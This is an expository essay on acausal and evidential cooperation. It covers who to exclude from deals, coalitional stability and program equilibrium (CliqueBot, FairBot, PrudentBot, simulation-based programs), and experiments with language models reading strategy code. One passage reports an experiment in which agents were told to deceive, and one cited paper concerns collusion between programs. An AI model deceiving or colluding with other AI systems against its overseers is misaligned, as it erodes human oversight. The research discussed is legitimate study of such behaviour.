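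If the players could observe one another and play many rounds, they could also cooperate without acausal reasoning. Oesterheld notes that in a repeated donation circle, everyone could play tit for tat, helping the next player only if the previous player helped them in the last round. But Alice's help then comes back to her only if every other player passes it on. If each does so 90% of the time, it returns with probability 0.81 in a circle of three, 0.59 in a circle of six and 0.14 in a circle of twenty. Acausal cooperation depends instead on the correlation between neighbours, which doesn't fall as the circle grows.

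A long circle is still more likely to include two neighbours who are weakly correlated. Suppose Bob's correlation with Alice is only 0.1, while the other neighbours' correlations are 0.9. Bob expects 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70, so he refuses. If Carol knows this, she expects nothing from Bob and refuses too, and then Alice has no reason to pay. Alice can therefore lose the deal because of Bob even if she is nearly certain that Carol thinks as she does.

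### Leaving someone out and cheating

An agent who excludes a type may lose nothing when others copy her. For example, if two civilizations follow Gloor's heuristic of helping mainly the values they know best, each leaves out the values the other favours, but both get help from agents who know their values.

The case is different if Alice plans to keep her resources while others cooperate, because this plan benefits her only if the others don't adopt it. Suppose she publicly endorses the deal in the circle but secretly keeps her dollar. At a correlation of 0.5, she saves $1 but lowers the help she can expect by $1.50. At a correlation of 0.2, she would lose only $0.60, but then she had no reason to join the deal. Whenever cheating would leave her better off, she would do just as well by openly refusing to join.

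Cheating tempts people because it often works in ordinary cooperation, where the benefit comes from how others react. Anyone who convincingly pretends to have helped gets the same reaction without helping, and help that nobody notices brings no reward. Oesterheld mentions governments that heavily publicize international agreements that have little effect. In an acausal deal, nobody sees what the agent does, so she gains nothing by pretending. Her decision is evidence about what similar agents actually do, including in secret.

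The same applies to half-hearted cooperation. Oesterheld warns against talking at length about cooperation without seriously trying to serve other values, and against spending time on how others might cheat. If everyone in the circle paid only 50 cents to give $1.50, each would gain $1 instead of $2. If each paid the full dollar but first used up 50 cents' worth of effort worrying about the others, each would gain $1.50.

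Gloor describes a less obvious case, which concerns how carefully agents think. His Complicatedists, who have unusual priorities, might put all their effort into a popular project that does little for them, trusting other agents to be diligent enough to notice their own opportunities to help rare values. But if the Complicatedists never look for such opportunities themselves, they have little reason to expect others to. Agents who already benefit from the popular project have even less reason to look beyond it.

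### Agents who give and never receive

In the circle, everyone who gives can also receive. Oesterheld removes this feature in the donation ladder, where players stand in a line without knowing their positions. Each can either keep $2 or give the next player $5, but the first player can't receive anything and the last has nobody to give to.

With 100 players, each has a 99% chance of having someone behind her. If they are exact copies, cooperating is worth 0.99 × $5 = $4.95 and defecting is worth $2. If the correlation between neighbours is only 0.5, cooperating raises a player's expected receipts by about $2.48, which still exceeds $2. At that correlation, cooperating beats defecting only if the ladder has at least six players, because in a shorter one the chance of being first is too high.

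The argument fails when players know their positions. No. 1 has nobody behind her, so she keeps her $2. No. 2 foresees this and keeps his, and so does everyone else up to No. 100. No. 42's situation is almost the same as No. 41's, but he defects because he has worked out what the first 41 players will do.

Oesterheld suggests that players far down the list might do better not to think the argument through. If No. 42 simply assumes that the player behind him will choose as he does, players with similar numbers may do the same. No. 1 can hardly avoid noticing that nobody is behind her. The others can cooperate only as long as they don't think the argument through, which is a fragile basis for a deal among agents who are supposed to reason well.

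Updatelessness gives No. 1 herself a reason to help. Before learning her position, she would have chosen a plan to give, worth $4.95, over a plan to keep, worth $2. If she sticks to that plan, she gives up $2 and gets nothing, and No. 2 no longer has a defector behind him. This can work even if only some players are updateless. Suppose a share *u* of the 100 players are updateless and act alike, while the rest always defect. Before the updateless players know their positions, giving is worth 0.99 × *u* × $5 to each of them, so they should give if *u* is above about 40%.

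An ordinary evidential reasoner in first place would still keep the money. Armstrong would presumably agree with her, as he does with the agent who learns that the coin came up tails.

Few real agents can be sure that they are first. Oesterheld imagines the leader of a civilization that finds a much more primitive one. Her advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources, because it can't resist or repay her. But most civilizations conceal themselves, so she doesn't know whether a stronger one will someday find hers. Suppose that destroying the primitive civilization would gain her 1 unit, that her own destruction would lose her 100, and that a stronger civilization has a 5% chance of finding hers. If sparing the primitive civilization makes it 30 percentage points more likely that the stronger one spares hers, she expects to save 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5 units, which is more than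 the 1 unit she would gain by destroying it, so she should reject her advisers' recommendation.

Concealment helps maintain this restraint because it keeps the strongest civilization from learning that it is the strongest. If all civilizations displayed their power, the strongest would know it had nobody to fear, and it would still have a reason to spare the others only if it were updateless.

A hierarchy can also come from what agents value. Oesterheld's example is Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and thinks that ordinary computation can't produce it. He believes that some universes consist only of computation, and that their inhabitants reason much as he does and have goals he could easily serve. They can't produce anything he values. Oesterheld thinks Luca should still help them, because this makes it more likely that other agents, including some he can't help, will further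 his goals. This is plausible if Luca can expect such agents to exist. He knows that someone is below him on the ladder, but unlike No. 1, he has no evidence that he is at the top.

### Whether the two conclusions are consistent

Oesterheld concludes that an agent should be willing to help others who can't repay her, but that she can leave out agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. These conclusions may seem to conflict, since neither group gives her anything.

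They are consistent because the two exclusions affect her differently when others copy them. Almost every agent has some possible benefactor it can't repay, so a rule against helping those who can't repay could affect almost anyone. But a rule excluding agents who never cooperate superrationally can't affect an agent who does, and she knows this when she adopts it. Regan's agents, who cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, likewise lose nothing by leaving out the unwilling.

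For this to work, a superrational cooperator has to be anyone who cooperates with somebody, even if not with the agent who is deciding. Oesterheld describes a multiverse in which some universes have very simple laws. Their inhabitants have little reason to believe in other universes, so they cooperate superrationally only among themselves. Inhabitants of more complex universes know about them and could help them, but will never get anything back. Oesterheld thinks they should help anyway, because there are probably value systems that they don't know about either. If they leave out everyone who is unaware of them, agents they are unaware of may leave them out too.

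Limiting the deal to "superrational" agents can also exclude some who belong in it. A commenter on the FAQ by Nguyen and Aldred notes that ECL could in principle work even with a rock, if someone believed the rock was more likely to fall when she acted in a certain way. Nobody should believe that about rocks, but the example shows that the evidence comes from the correlation and that the other side doesn't have to reason about it. An agent who has never heard of superrationality may be generous for much the same reasons as the reducer of suffering. Before she leaves him out, she should check that his choices are uncorrelated with hers.

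Agents who can help nobody are a harder case, because a rule that leaves them out can stop all giving. Oesterheld's argument for leaving out non-cooperators seems to support such a rule, since it doesn't seem to threaten anyone who can help someone. But suppose that 100 updateless players on the ladder adopt it. No. 99 then keeps her $2, because the only player she could help is No. 100, who can help nobody. Since No. 99 now helps nobody, No. 98 has the same reason to leave her out, and so on up the list until nobody gives anything. Oesterheld considers any limit narrower than superrational cooperators risky, and the ladder shows that the risk can be real even when a rule seems harmless to the agents who adopt it. The same rule would do no harm in the circle, because everyone there can help someone who can help someone else.

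Correlation comes in degrees, so an agent might also consider leaving out those who resemble her least. In a two-player game, each player gains more from helping a close match than a distant one. Oesterheld leaves open whether this holds for more complicated arrangements. It doesn't hold in the circle, where Alice's gain depends on how much Carol resembles her, so Bob's being unlike Alice is no reason for her to drop him.

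DiGiovanni and Buhler's doubts about correlation across different values apply here, since agents with different values may be unlikely to copy the exclusion. If so, the reducer of suffering risks little by leaving art lovers out. In the example with 100 agents, suppose her correlation with the others is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Each agent who might help her is then worth only 0.3 units, so she could drop the 40 who can't repay her unless more than 133 one-way benefactors might copy her. But the 60 who can repay her are also worth only 0.3 units each, less than the 1 unit she gives up for each of them, so she should refuse the whole deal.

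### When two players gain at a third's expense

So far, an excluded agent has at worst received nothing. Finnveden describes a game in which a deal between two players leaves the third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Call the players Alice, Bob and Carol. Each has a button:

- Alice's takes $1 from her and $1 from Carol, and gives Bob $3.
- Bob's takes $1 from him and $1 from Carol, and gives Alice $3.
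- Carol's takes $1 from her, and gives Alice and Bob $1 each.

They can also transfer money to one another. If nobody presses a button, everyone gets nothing. If only Alice and Bob press theirs, each gains $3 − $1 = $2 and Carol loses $2. If all three press, Alice and Bob gain $3 each and Carol loses $3.

No transfer can make a three-way deal acceptable to everyone. Alice and Bob can get $2 each without Carol, so neither will accept less. Carol would have nothing if nobody cooperated, so she won't accept a loss, like the agents in *Acausal trade* who join only if they gain. Together they would need at least $4, but each button adds only $1 to their combined money, so they can share at most $3.

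Finnveden's own algorithm would look for a deal that leaves all three better off than if nobody cooperated, such as $1 each. But Alice can reason that if she makes a deal with Bob and ignores Carol, Bob will probably do the same, which is all she needs. Finnveden thinks this two-person deal is more likely. Excluding Carol passes the test in this game because only Bob's copying matters to Alice, and when he copies the exclusion, he harms Carol.

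Carol might still limit her losses. If she takes the deal between Alice and Bob as settled, she could press her button because doing so would be evidence that they will compensate her. Finnveden suggests she might lose $1.50 instead of $2. Alice and Bob would each transfer $0.75 to her and keep $2.25, so all three would do better than if she had stayed out.

This arrangement needs strong correlations. Carol pays $1 hoping to receive $1.50, while Alice pays $0.75 hoping that Carol's button brings her $1. Alice therefore needs a correlation with Carol above 0.75. A transfer of about $0.71 would suit both sides at slightly lower correlations, but no transfer works if the correlations are below about 0.71. Finnveden isn't sure that Carol could reasonably hold the required beliefs. Agents usually have a reason to cooperate because others might otherwise stop cooperating, but Carol would like Alice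 and Bob to stop.

### Whether a favourable subgroup should break away

Treutlein treats such cases as a problem of coalitional stability. A deal is stable if no subgroup could make all its members strictly better off by leaving and making its own deal. The set of stable outcomes is called the core. If the deal among everyone is unstable, agents have to work out which smaller group to join and reach the same answer without talking.

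In his first example, Alice can produce 3 units for herself, 2.5 units each for herself and Bob, or 2 units for each of the three players. Bob has the corresponding options. Carol can produce 3 units for herself, or half a unit each for Alice and Bob.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alice and Bob deal without Carol | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution for all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |

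The Nash solution gives Carol the most, although she does nothing for the other two. Alice and Bob can each get 0.67 more by leaving her out, so the deal among all three is unstable. A deal between just Alice and Bob is stable, and it leaves Carol no worse off than with no deal.

The smaller deal also requires less similarity. To join Bob in it, Alice gives up 0.5 units for the chance of 2.5 from him, so she needs a correlation above 0.2. Under the Nash solution, she gives up about 0.83 for the chance of about 2.17, so she needs a correlation above 0.38.

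Treutlein's second example is closer to Finnveden's game, because a deal between Alice and Bob harms Carol. When Alice pursues her own goal, she produces 5 units for herself and, as a side effect, 5 for Carol. The same is true of Bob. If Alice and Bob work on a goal they share, each produces 4 units for Alice, 4 for Bob and none for Carol. They also have an option that produces 3 for each of them and 6 for Carol. Carol always produces 5 for herself.

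| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Alice and Bob deal without Carol | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Alice and Bob both choose the option that favours Carol | 6 | 6 | 17 |

All three would be better off with the last outcome than with no deal, but Alice and Bob prefer 8 to 6. If Carol insists on the 15 she would get without a deal, no outcome is stable, because Alice and Bob can get 8 each only if both work on their shared goal, which leaves Carol with 5. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the no-deal outcome as the disagreement point. Carol can't count on Alice and Bob to keep pursuing separate goals when they would both gain by working together.

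He proves that a stable outcome always exists if the players' contributions add together and each subgroup expects outsiders to make whatever deals suit them, but not to issue threats. By this definition, the outcome 8, 8 and 5 is stable in the second example. He tentatively suggests measuring each player's gains from what she could secure alone if the others made the deals that were worst for her. Carol's baseline is then 5 instead of 15. But using this baseline doesn't ensure that the Nash solution picks a stable outcome. In the first example, each player can secure only 3 alone, so the Nash solution gives the same terms as before, and Alice and Bob still do better by leaving.

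A favourable subgroup can therefore have good reason to break away, but only if its members know they belong to it. In these games Alice knows she isn't Carol. Suppose instead that she expects to play many such games, sometimes in Carol's position, and that whoever is then in Alice's position will treat her as she treats Carol now. In Treutlein's first example, the smaller deal gives her 0.67 more when she is one of the pair and 2.67 less when she isn't. She should therefore prefer to include everyone if she expects to be in Carol's position more than a fifth of the time.

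If she is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, and the units are comparable across them, her average payoffs are:

| | No deal | Two deal without the third | All three included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's game | $0 | $0.67 | $1 |
| Treutlein's first example | 3 | 4.33 | 4.78 |
| Treutlein's second example | 8.33 | 7 | 9.67 |

Including everyone is best in all three games. In Treutlein's second example, an agent who doesn't know her position would rather have no deal than a rule that lets pairs break away. An updateless agent would act on these averages even after learning that she was Alice, but an ordinary evidential reasoner would do so only if she still expected to be in Carol's position at some point.

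### A checklist for exclusions

An agent who wants to leave a type out can check the exclusion as follows:

1. Write down the reason that actually moved her, without mentioning her name or anything true only of her. If the plan works only as long as others don't copy it, she is planning to cheat.
2. Identify the agents who could help her, including those she can't help, and estimate how many would leave her out for the same reason.
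3. Compare the help she would lose with what she would save. If her correlation with those agents is too low for the loss to matter, check that the rest of the deal is still worth making.
4. Ask whether the exclusion pays only because she knows her position. If so, estimate how often she will be in the excluded position, and decide whether to keep to the plan she would have made before she knew.
5. Go through the agents who remain and see whether any of them now has a reason to drop out, leave someone else out or form a smaller group. If so, repeat the comparison with the group that would be left.

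## Choosing partners when programs can read each other

An agent using this checklist has to rely on estimates, because she can't inspect the agents she might leave out. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each write a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. That code fully specifies the counterpart, so Alice can decide exactly which programs hers will cooperate with.

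### A program that cooperates only with its copies

McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) studied this game, and Tennenholtz (2004) named its solution in *Program equilibrium*. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. Tennenholtz starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files.

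All three describe essentially the same cooperative program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

With Hofstadter's payoffs, two players who both submit CliqueBot get $3 each. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most $1, so she has no reason to switch. CliqueBot is also safe against every other program, because it cooperates only with a program certain to cooperate back. Alice's choice affects what Bob's program reads, as in the game where policies observe their similarity, so even a follower of causal decision theory could submit CliqueBot.

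Two programs can be in equilibrium when both cooperate, but also when both always defect. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* recounts Tennenholtz's proof that players can sustain any pair of strategies that gives each at least what she could guarantee herself. For example, Alice's program might always cooperate while Bob's cooperates half the time, which gives her $1.50 and him $4 on average.

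CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to make it defect. Suppose ten equally large groups each use a slightly different version of CliqueBot and meet at random. A program meets its own version a tenth of the time, so it earns 0.1 × $3 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.20 on average, although everyone could have earned $3 by cooperating. Alice could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

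### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Alice cares about what Bob's program does, not how he wrote it. Her program could run his to find out, but if his program does the same, each run starts another and neither finishes.

FairBot instead looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Its proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as everything provable from these axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

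It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles which one occurs. The theorem applies when a formal system can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof in that system, then the statement is true. In that case, the system can also prove the statement itself. This is surprising because it means a system can prove that its own proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement.

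Suppose Alice and Bob have each written their own version of FairBot. Let *A* be the statement that Alice's program cooperates with Bob's, and *B* the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's.

1. If *A* has a proof, Bob's program will find it and cooperate, which makes *B* true. In the same way, if *B* has a proof, *A* is true.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would provide a proof of each. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, it is true.
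3. Peano Arithmetic can establish all of this from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
4. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

This argument does not require the two programs to have the same code. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different systems of axioms. A practical FairBot would have to stop searching at some maximum proof length, but it still cooperates with itself if the maximum is high enough.

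The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because Löb's theorem now yields a proof of defection. When the program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code produces the other, so the two must make opposite moves, and FairBot can't cooperate with a defector. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result with Lean, software that verifies proofs, as part of a Lean version of the whole theory. It runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models.

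### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so earns $3 when it could have had $5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake, and they designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The other program would defect against a program that always defects.

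An unconditional cooperator fails the test because it would cooperate with a defector. FairBot passes, and so does another PrudentBot.

PrudentBot needs an extra axiom, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, to prove how the other program would treat a defector. FairBot, for example, defects against a defector because it can't find a proof that the defector will cooperate. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so PrudentBot can show that no such proof exists only by assuming consistency, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove about itself. Without this axiom, PrudentBot couldn't even cooperate with its own copies.

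Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't cooperate with FairBot while defecting against an unconditional cooperator if it checks only how others act toward it. Both would provably cooperate with it, so to tell them apart it has to check how they act toward another program.

Barasz and colleagues respond to the objection that it is wrong to take advantage of a program for being generous. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so she is formally playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an unconditional cooperator. Nobody thinks she should repay the virus by infecting her friends. The example works because the virus doesn't respond to her and she doesn't care what happens to it. If she cared about viruses as much as about her friends, the payoffs would change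 and she would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Three classes of partner

The table below shows the result of every pairing of the five programs. In each cell, the first letter is the move of the program on the left, the second is the move of the program at the top, and the amount is what the program on the left earns.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects | Average |
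|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | CC, $3 | DD, $1 | DD, $1 | DC, $5 | DD, $1 | $2.20 |
| FairBot | DD, $1 | CC, $3 | CC, $3 | CC, $3 | DD, $1 | $2.20 |
| PrudentBot | DD, $1 | CC, $3 | CC, $3 | DC, $5 | DD, $1 | $2.60 |
| Always cooperates | CD, $0 | CC, $3 | CD, $0 | CC, $3 | CD, $0 | $1.20 |
| Always defects | DD, $1 | DD, $1 | DD, $1 | DC, $5 | DD, $1 | $1.80 |

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies. FairBot cooperates with every program it can prove will reciprocate. PrudentBot cooperates with programs that reciprocate and that an unconditional defector couldn't exploit. None of the three ever cooperates with a program that defects, so CliqueBot's selectivity makes it no safer than the others, and it loses $2 each time it meets FairBot or PrudentBot. CliqueBot matches FairBot's average only because the table includes an exact copy of CliqueBot. If we added a second FairBot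 with different code, FairBot's average would rise to $2.33 and CliqueBot's would fall to $2.

PrudentBot does better than FairBot only against unconditional cooperators, but this advantage can help protect a whole population from defectors. Suppose a share *s* of the programs always cooperate and the rest are FairBots. All of them earn $3, so nothing stops the unconditional cooperators from becoming more common. A newcomer that always defects would earn 1 + 4*s* dollars, which is more than $3 if over half the population always cooperates. If the rest are PrudentBots instead, unconditional cooperators earn only 3*s* dollars, while PrudentBots earn 3 + 2*s*. If higher-earning programs become more common, few unconditional cooperators will be left for a defector to exploit.

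PrudentBot doesn't exclude every exploitable program, because it tests them against only one exploiter. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program that it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with JustBot, because JustBot treats it just as FairBot does. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code, and defects against everything else, would exploit JustBot. Judging a counterpart by how it treats another program is risky if the counterpart can tell that program apart from you.

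No program is best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write another that cooperates with every program except that one. TrollBot, an example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. It would therefore cooperate with an unconditional cooperator and defect against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such programs to arise naturally, so they consider PrudentBot good enough for the opponents one is likely to meet, which is a judgement about the population that mathematics can't settle.

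### Running the other program

Proofs are hard to find when the other program is something like a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld returns to the idea of running the other program and avoids the endless loop by adding randomness. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the other program's move.

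Suppose the probability is 5% and two of these programs meet. Each run has a 5% chance of being the last, so a chain has 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies it, so both players' programs always cooperate. Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates 5% of the time and earns $0.95 on average, slightly less than FairBot's $1. The defector earns $1.20 on average, far less than the $3 it could have earned by cooperating.

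Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, since both in effect start by cooperating and then copy the other player. Like FairBot, it cooperates with unconditional cooperators. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it is also in a cooperative equilibrium with FairBot, even though FairBot looks for proofs and Oesterheld's program runs simulations. So a class of reciprocators can include programs that reach their decisions in different ways.

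The method fails with three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that if each program has to simulate two others, each run starts nearly two more on average. With a 5% chance that a run ends without simulating anyone, the average is 1.9, so the number of runs tends to keep growing. Barasz and colleagues also leave games with more than two players as an open problem.

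### Language models as readers and judges

People have found it hard to write programs that use an opponent's code well. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models may be better at reading code, and two recent papers test them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised class names, and 84.2% when they had replaced nearly every meaningful name in the code. A prudent player also needs to know how a strategy treats defectors,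 which the test doesn't cover. FairBot and an unconditional cooperator would both count as cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs over ten rounds, seeing the opponent's previous program each time. The programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first round, and after that the agents mostly adapted their own programs between rounds. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of agents told to cooperate and populations told to deceive were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over the population. Because the agents could learn from earlier rounds, the results are weak evidence about deals that agents make only once.

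Glass replaces code with short descriptions of strategies in plain English. One player decides whether to split a sum equally with another or keep it all, and a language model reads both descriptions and applies the first player's strategy. Nine strategies each played both roles against all nine, including themselves. By Glass's measure of utility, sharing costs the giver 0.68 and is worth 3.43 to the recipient. Five of the strategies did as follows:

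| Strategy | Shares with | Number it shared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they are too generous | 3 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Those who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 57.65 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | No one | 0 | 40.43 |

Mirror resembles FairBot, while the coalition is even more selective than PrudentBot. The coalition gained about 3.38 by sharing with five fewer strategies than Mirror did. But Chivalry didn't share with the coalition, because the coalition took from the unconditional sharer. The coalition lost 3.43 as a result, so one strategy's response was enough to cancel the gain. If Chivalry had shared with it, the coalition would have won easily.

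Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions in this tournament, and two other models matched 79 and 78 of them. The ranking still depends on which nine strategies Glass included and on how the judge handles two Mirrors, each of which shares only if the other would. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but with two Mirrors it is consistent for both to share or for both to refuse, and the model happened to choose sharing.

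### When the code is hidden

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans can't. FairBot can cooperate with a huge variety of programs at no risk, because it cooperates only once it has proved that the other program will do the same. The reducer of suffering can't read a distant art lover's code, so she has to rely on probabilities instead of proof, and she may end up helping agents who do nothing for her.

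She also can't combine knowledge with cooperation as FairBot does. FairBot cooperates once it has proved that the other program will, and its author has reason to write it that way because the other program's move depends on what FairBot does. If the reducer of suffering learned only that an art lover was going to help her, she would have reason to keep her resources. To know more without losing the deal, she would need to see *why* the art lover was helping, which is roughly what PrudentBot checks.

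Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about hidden code. If each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player's program, and players don't randomise between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. But an equilibrium test assumes that Bob's program stays the same when Alice switches hers. Someone who treats her choice as evidence about a similar player's choice rejects that assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out acausal deals. It does show that they can't rely on the threat of defection that sustains cooperation among CliqueBots and FairBots.

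When programs have only partial information about each other, the result depends on how cautious they are. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight kinds of program imperfect signals about their opponents, on a scale from 0 for no information to 1 for certain identification. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would knowingly cooperate with. In one series of tests, programs that required 50% confidence could sustain full cooperation once the signals reached 0.14, while those that required 80% needed 0.48 and those that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact levels depend on the programs and signals, but an agent who insists on FairBot's standard of proof will make no deals with counterparts she can't fully inspect.

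CliqueBot's problem with stray comments, on the other hand, disappears when nobody can read the code. CliqueBot defects against a near-copy because it is programmed to compare text. Two people who reason alike make no such comparison, so a small difference between them matters only if it affects how they decide.
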